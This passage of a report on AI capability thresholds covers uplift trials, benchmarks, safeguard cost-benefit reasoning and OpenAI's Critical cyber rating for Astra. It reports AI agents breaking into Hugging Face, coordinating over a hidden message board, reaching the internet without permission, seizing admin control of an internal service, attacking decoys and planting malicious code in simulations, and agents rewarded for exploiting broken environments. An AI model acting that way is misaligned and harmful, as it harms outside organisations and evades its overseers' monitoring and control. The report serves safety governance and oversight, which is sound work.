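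The smaller results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than those without it, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

#### Why the experts' score did not carry over

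Poor elicitation probably explains some of the shortfall. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes, particularly in molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, errors that a beginner is unlikely to notice.

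Other studies suggest the result depends heavily on who is using the model and for what. OpenAI reports that, in a project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 found a way to make a cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. The model proposed changes over repeated rounds of experiments, which is very different from answering a beginner's questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices did far better with AI than with the internet alone on work done entirely on a computer. So hands-on work seems to be a bottleneck for beginners, though not necessarily for trained biologists.

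The trial also does not perfectly match OpenAI's High threshold in biology, which concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic technical background in the field. Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and half were not studying biology or a related subject. People who know a little more might benefit more from a model, because they can tell when it is wrong.

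The participants began with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available only in August, for the last part of the trial. Developers have since released several generations of better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk, and a developer who cited it to defend a late-2026 model would be ignoring that warning.

### High scores without consistency

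A newer benchmark measures the gap between doing something once and doing it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The Google researchers gave each question six times to each of 18 models.

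The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, so one mistake in 16 answers counted as failure. The same five models averaged 86% on that score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93% on a single try to 74%.

Much of that fall comes from errors compounding over repeated attempts. A model that made random mistakes 2.2% of the time, as Astra did, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. Astra did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. An assessor should find out which kind of mistake a model makes, because repeating a task will overcome random mistakes but not consistent ones. Averaged across all 18 models, each kind accounted for about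 half of the shortfall.

The benchmark also exaggerates how unreliable models are in general. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly.

How much inconsistency matters for a capability threshold depends on what the model is supposed to do. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but a company automating its research has to find the mistakes in work that looks finished, which uses up some of the time saved. Inconsistency is therefore a better reason to doubt a claim about self-improvement than a claim about hacking.

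### What it would take to lower an assessment

If an unexpected success can raise an estimate of what a model can do, it seems fair that disappointing results in the field should be able to lower one. They can, but only if a model above the threshold would probably have produced better results. That gives a field study five requirements to meet:

1. It tests the model in question, or a stronger one, with tools at least as good.
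2. Its users are as skilled and motivated as the people in the threat model, and refusals don't hold them back.
3. It measures the ability that the threshold describes.
4. Its range of uncertainty excludes any effect large enough to matter. "No significant difference" isn't enough.
5. The people and tasks that would have benefited most have not dropped out.

None of the three trials meets all five for a model of late 2026.

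| Requirement | Becker and colleagues' trial | METR's second trial | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | No | No | No |
| Capable users | Partly; expert programmers, but many were new to the main tool | Partly; the keenest users stayed away | No; beginners with four hours of training |
| Right ability | No; speed on familiar software | No; speed on chosen software tasks | Partly; separate steps, with materials supplied |
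| Excludes a large effect | Yes | On paper | No; allows a 2.6-fold benefit |
| Nobody important missing | Mostly | No | Yes; the analysis counted dropouts as failures |

The rule is easier to satisfy for some thresholds than for others. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement concerns the model's effect on all of its researchers, so a good enough study of ordinary use could count fully as evidence for or against the model having reached it. OpenAI could take agents away from randomly chosen teams for a month and have managers judge the value of the results without knowing which teams those were. METR suggests something similar for future surveys, with some respondents actually losing their AI tools for a month. An employer can also require people to take part, which would avoid most of the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. If the teams without agents did nearly as well, OpenAI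 would have a strong reason to rate the model below High, even if one researcher had achieved something remarkable with it.

No study of ordinary users could do the same for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. That threshold concerns what a model can do by itself, so a model could meet it even if most people who try to hack with the model fail.

The waterworks developer is in between, because its threshold concerns what an untrained person can do with the model. Suppose it recruits 100 motivated beginners, gives them a good scaffold and the current model with refusals removed, and pays a large bonus to anyone who breaks into a realistic copy of a utility's network. If all 100 fail, the upper bound on a beginner's chance of success is about 3%. That would be a good reason to lower the estimate. It would be less reassuring if the developer expected a thousand criminals to try, since a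 3% success rate would mean 30 break-ins.

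## Acting on the evidence: interim safeguards, new tests and the final decision

A trial with 100 beginners could take months, but the waterworks developer, whose model has just taken over a test computer, has to decide this week whether to release the model. The developer therefore needs a default, which is an assumption about the model's level that it will act on until someone shows the assumption is wrong.

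### Choosing a default

The developer could treat the model as below the threshold until someone shows otherwise. This avoids needless expense, and it makes sense where the safeguards are expensive and the harm is easy to reverse. But the developer might not learn that a model can attack a utility until such an attack happens.

The more cautious default is to treat the model as above the threshold until tests rule that out, but tests can rarely rule out an ability. Excluding a success rate of 0.07%, for example, takes more than 4,000 straight failures. A developer that applied this default to every model would therefore keep nearly all of them under its strictest safeguards indefinitely.

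A workable compromise is to assume that a model is below the threshold until there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a jump in test scores or an unexpected takeover. After that, the developer needs evidence that the model is below the threshold.

Developers sometimes use the cautious default more widely than that. In December 2025, before any of its models had a High rating for cybersecurity, OpenAI began planning as though new models could pose a High risk. This was practical because a High rating doesn't stop development.

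OpenAI now applies the same default to individual alarms. If its monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### A 10% chance in numbers

Suppose the waterworks developer puts the chance that its model is above the threshold at 10% and needs six weeks to find out. All of these figures are invented:

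- Interim safeguards would cost $2 million over the six weeks.
- If the model is above the threshold and has no extra safeguards, there is a 5% chance that someone will use it in that time to cause a disaster costing $1 billion. The expected loss is therefore $50 million.
- The safeguards would prevent 80% of that loss.

The expected benefit of the safeguards is 0.10 × 0.80 × $50 million = $4 million, which is twice their cost. The developer should adopt them even though the model is probably below the threshold.

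In general, safeguards are worth having when p × e × L > C, where p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, e is the share of the loss that the safeguards prevent, L is the expected loss without them if the model is above, and C is their cost. The developer breaks even when p = C / (e × L), which is 5% in this example. So it doesn't need to settle whether the right estimate is 10% or 30%, because both are above 5%.

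It should also compare sets of safeguards. If monitoring alone costs $200,000 and prevents half the loss, its net benefit is $2.3 million when p is 10%, compared with $2 million for the full set. The extra safeguards are worth their extra cost only if p is above 12%.

A new test can save more money than it costs if it lets the developer end the precautions early. If a $300,000 test could settle the question in two weeks, the developer would have a 90% chance of lifting the full safeguards four weeks sooner, an expected saving of about $1.2 million.

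The developer may still decline to act, because most of the loss from the disaster would fall on other people. If it expected to bear only a tenth of that loss, its break-even point would be 50% instead of 5%. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company that pays for the safeguards.

### What false alarms cost

If the developer's 10% estimates are accurate, nine in ten of these precautions will prove unnecessary. Even counting those, the developer would spend $20 million over ten such scares to prevent an expected loss of $40 million.

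But it leaves out the cost to everyone else. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and might block legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. If the waterworks developer's safeguards cost defenders $3 million in this way, the total cost rises to $5 million and the full set is no longer justified at 10%.

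Frequent alarms can also make staff careless. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000, and a million sessions include two real break-in attempts. Even if it catches both, about 100 of its 102 alarms will be false. Stopping a major training run 100 times would be far more disruptive than pausing 100 sessions for half an hour each, and people who have seen 50 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one. OpenAI deliberately made the first safeguards for its long-running model conservative, and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often.

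There is also an objection of principle, which is that a threshold should let everyone know in advance which abilities will lead to which safeguards. If every surprising event leads to the strictest safeguards, the written definition no longer determines which ones apply, and a developer can't plan around it. Staff might even stop looking for odd behaviour, because finding some would delay their work.

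Interim safeguards needn't change the formal finding. The developer can act on a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, while still requiring the model to meet the threshold's wording before announcing that it has. But this works only if the interim measures have an end date and a test that could justify lifting them. If they continue for years without a decision, the objection is correct, because a single worrying observation has in effect become the threshold.

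### The signals before the break-in

The events before the Hugging Face break-in show the danger of letting odd behaviour continue until its importance is obvious. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

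The clearest warning came on 5 July, when responders investigating the failure of the internal software service found evidence that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI treated this as a security fault to repair and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also reported that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the importance of the message board. The internal team's observations from May had apparently not reached those leaders in a form they could use.

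Taking control of the service also showed what the models could do, so someone should have asked whether they were stronger than their ratings. Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, staff would probably have paused the run on 27 June, because they could not have shown that a real intrusion was a false alarm.

To judge the people on call fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. But they were deciding about a single evaluation, and pausing it for a few days would have caused so little disruption that even a small chance of something serious would have justified it.

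### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI was much quicker to act on its doubts about Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical capability in cybersecurity. It isolated test environments more strictly and protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) better. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

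Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other uses of Astra. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra was Critical, but at that point the company had only said it could not rule this out.

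It is hard to tell how much of the pause was due to Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. In September, however, it said the two-week pause followed the break-in and gave the company time to strengthen its training systems. Both statements could be true, but we can't conclude that doubt about a threshold would have stopped training without the incident.

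#### The evidence for the finding

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company had used public and private benchmarks and expert-led assessments, and it described three results.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 known browser flaws of which Claude Mythos Preview had exploited 18. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen information about these flaws during training (contamination), so it built a new version with 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the same part of Chrome. On this version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. Astra also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

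The two zero-days are better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported. They are also a small example of incidental evidence turning up in a planned test.

In the expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to escape its sandbox and take control of the computer. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system.

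These results fit the zero-day condition in OpenAI's definition of Critical, which requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. But the examples OpenAI described involve only browser software and one operating system, though its private benchmarks may have covered more. If they didn't, OpenAI read "many" generously, and critics could ask why the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which used zero-days in two products, never received a public rating. OpenAI could answer that browsers and operating systems are much better defended than the products the research model attacked, and that it could repeat its tests of Astra.

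#### What it means that planned tests were enough

OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the company reached its first Critical finding without relying on that incident. This is a success for planned testing. OpenAI noticed a jump in scores, acted within days, replaced a benchmark it distrusted and decided in 25 days.

Incidents may still be necessary as evidence. Planned tests found that Astra was Critical after an older kind of model had broken into another company, and alarm over that break-in may have made OpenAI test Astra harder. A model related to Astra had also taken part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own servers on 19 July, so OpenAI had some incidental evidence about Astra's family even though Astra itself was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

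The finding also leaves a gap in OpenAI's testing. Nothing OpenAI described on 1 September tested the strategy condition, in which a model is given only a general goal and attacks a hardened target from start to finish. The break-in was the best evidence about that ability, and OpenAI had already shut down the model involved.

#### Restarting before the announcement

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical finding. The framework allows development of a Critical model to continue with adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had set new safety and security requirements for the run. But outsiders learned of the restart and the finding at the same time, so they had no chance to question beforehand whether the requirements were strict enough.

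OpenAI also judged that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI also adds filters, monitors risky accounts more closely, and restricts who can use the most advanced abilities.

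*Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause after the one in August. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time an incident led directly to the pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

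### The UK institute's test of a whole network

In December, an outside body, the AI Security Institute, reported on something close to the strategy condition. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built without deliberately adding a way to break in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and expected it to withstand attack for some time.

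| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). All 12 runs succeeded, which implies a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent. That is reliable enough that there is no need to decide whether a single lucky run should count.

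The test had some limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary users. Nobody was defending the network. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so the runs don't show that Astra could have got in from outside.

The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence than this test in one respect, since agents had to get into a real company with a security team. But the institute's test provides a known number of attempts and a comparison with an older model, which the break-in does not. In the blog post accompanying its paper, the institute wrote that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Sol's failure also fits the minor part it played at Hugging Face.

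The institute's results confirmed the rating, but OpenAI could not have used them in its decision because they were published three months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

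Anthropic had used the cautious default more than a year earlier. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires these protections. It applied them because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model.

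This was a sensible way to limit the cautious default. Anthropic compared the new evidence with the evidence that had reassured it about previous models, and found that it no longer had that reassurance. It didn't demand proof that Opus 4 was harmless. It also ruled out the need for the next level up, ASL-4, so it did not have to place the model in the strictest category available by default.

Anthropic had its safeguards ready when it released the model, so it did not need to stop development. It aimed the new filters at a narrow range of topics to keep false alarms low, and strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI had a harder task with Astra because the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, and many of OpenAI's research systems did not yet meet the new standard.

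The two companies also followed up differently. OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a formal finding in less than four weeks. Anthropic kept its precaution and applied the same protections to later models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's approach is acceptable when the safeguards are a fairly light burden and each new model is likely to be more capable than the last. But outsiders never got a clear answer about whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

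### Turning an incident into a test

An incident-derived evaluation is a repeatable test built from behaviour first seen in an incident. It can provide the number of attempts and the comparison with other models that an incident usually lacks.

To build such a test, the waterworks developer would recreate the situation in exercise 31 and replace the computer that runs the exercises with an isolated decoy that looks valuable and records any attempt to attack it. It would then run the exercise hundreds of times with the same model, an older model and the next one. It should also vary the details, in case the behaviour depended on something trivial such as a file name.

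OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures, and reports that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. But its replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, partly because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect.

For that reason, the developer should also replay the event with the old model, which lacks the fix. If the old model misbehaves in 40 of 100 replays and the new one in 2, the fix has probably worked. But if the old model misbehaves in only 3, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the problem, and a good result for the new model is very weak evidence that the fix worked.

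#### The decoy test

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI surrounded the hardest tasks in ExploitGym with decoy systems. A model could work on its task or try to break into the decoys. OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra never tried and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

The decoy test measures propensity, because it counts how often a model tries to break in. A model that never tries could be either unable or unwilling. OpenAI published Astra's perfect result in the same announcement in which it rated the model Critical, so the model that scored better on the test was also more capable of hacking. A developer would be seriously mistaken to cite the test as evidence that Astra was below the threshold.

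The result is limited even as a measure of propensity. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, for example, seeing no attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Astra may also have recognised the decoys as decoys.

Results from a different set of simulations were less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model's propensities depend heavily on its instructions, tools and safeguards. But the second result is a good reason not to treat zero attempts on one kind of decoy as evidence of general restraint.

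An incident usually calls for a capability test as well. In this case, testers would give the model permission to break into an isolated copy of a defended company network, and would count how often it succeeded alone and in groups. Zero Energy is close to this test, except that it had no defenders and contained a set-up error.

#### Preparing for the last incident

A developer with a test for a known failure will be tempted to train the next model to pass it. The model may then learn to avoid only the situation tested. The waterworks developer could train its model never to touch the computer that runs the exercises, see a perfect score, and later find the model taking over the machine that stores the results.

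There is some reason to worry about this at OpenAI, because its training may have encouraged the behaviour. According to Axios, agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. Teaching a model to ignore decoys doesn't remove those rewards. OpenAI has also said it now grades models more carefully during reinforcement learning. If that works, it is a better remedy because it addresses the cause.

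The usual protection is to train on some incidents and test on others. A developer could also test on its competitors' incidents, which its own training is less likely to have covered. OpenAI made this somewhat easier in September by publishing reports on six cases with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how it would track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. OpenAI could likewise test its own models on Anthropic's evaluation incidents.

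### Who should decide

OpenAI's usual procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises and the company's leadership decides, can work for a formal finding. But it is too slow for an intrusion in progress, and it relies on junior staff to recognise which events to report.

The people who see an alarm should be able to stop the activity on their own authority, but they should not decide whether to restart it, because they may not know what other teams have seen. In July, someone who knew about the May observations might have objected to resuming the evaluations after two days.

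#### Assessors inside the company

Outside evaluators have often received a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is clearly right about the research model, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

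In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls. The team will examine training and internal use as well as formal evaluations, so it might notice something like the message board.

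Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings.

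That last restriction would have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce's staff had found a dangerous ability in that model, they could have told the board but not the public.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and considers the partners credible, but objects that the pilots provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up the right to veto their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions.

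Giving assessors access won't by itself change a decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence. The Apollo and Transluce pilots also focus on alignment, so neither assessor is specifically responsible for checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A developer could fix this by asking one of them for a written opinion whenever an incident might be relevant to a threshold, and by publishing its reasons if it disagrees with that opinion.

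#### Making the developer argue for continuing

A safety case is a more formal way to apply the cautious default. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

OpenAI's September guidelines apply the idea to large training runs, and cover technical safeguards and operational practices as well as incidents. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now, because each level of capability brings new and unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

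A safety case helps an assessor mainly because it lists the claims it depends on. Suppose the waterworks developer had argued that training could continue because the model could not escape its test environment, and had cited the model's low score as evidence. The takeover would contradict that claim, so the developer would have to stop or find another argument for continuing. Under a framework that relies on "holistic judgment", the developer could continue without explaining why.

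A weak reviewer could still accept a poor safety case. The developer writes the case, has an interest in its approval and may dismiss an inconvenient event as irrelevant. The person who approves the case should therefore not be responsible for the training schedule, and outside assessors should be able to read it.

### A decision procedure

A developer can follow these steps after a model shows an unexpected ability. The time limits are suggestions, and a dangerous event may call for shorter ones.

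1. Within 30 minutes, pause the activity unless staff can show that the alarm is false. Anyone on call can order the pause, but only someone outside the team running the activity can end it.
2. On the same day, save the logs of every attempt, including the failures. Keep an isolated copy of the exact model, because nobody can test a model that no longer exists.
3. Within two days, write down what the model achieved, who or what helped it, and which threshold it might bear on. Ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar. Make any reports that the law requires.
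4. Ask two people to estimate separately the probability that the model is above the threshold. If they differ widely, find out which fact they disagree about.
5. Work out the break-even probability for each available set of safeguards, counting harm to the public and the cost to legitimate users. If the estimate is above the break-even point for any of them, adopt the set with the largest net benefit.
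6. Set a date for the final decision, usually within six weeks. Before running any new test, record which results would lift the safeguards and which would lead to a finding that the model has crossed the threshold.
7. Test the ability and the propensity separately. Use the model that caused the event, an older model for comparison, and conditions at least as favourable as those in the incident.
8. Give the results to an outside assessor who can see the original logs, and ask for a written opinion.
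9. On the agreed date, compare all the evidence with each part of the threshold's wording. If the model meets it, make the finding and apply the full safeguards. If the evidence now puts the probability below the break-even point, lift the interim ones.
10. If the answer is still unclear, extend the interim safeguards once, for a fixed period. After that, treat the model as above the threshold unless the company's leadership publishes its reasons for doing otherwise.
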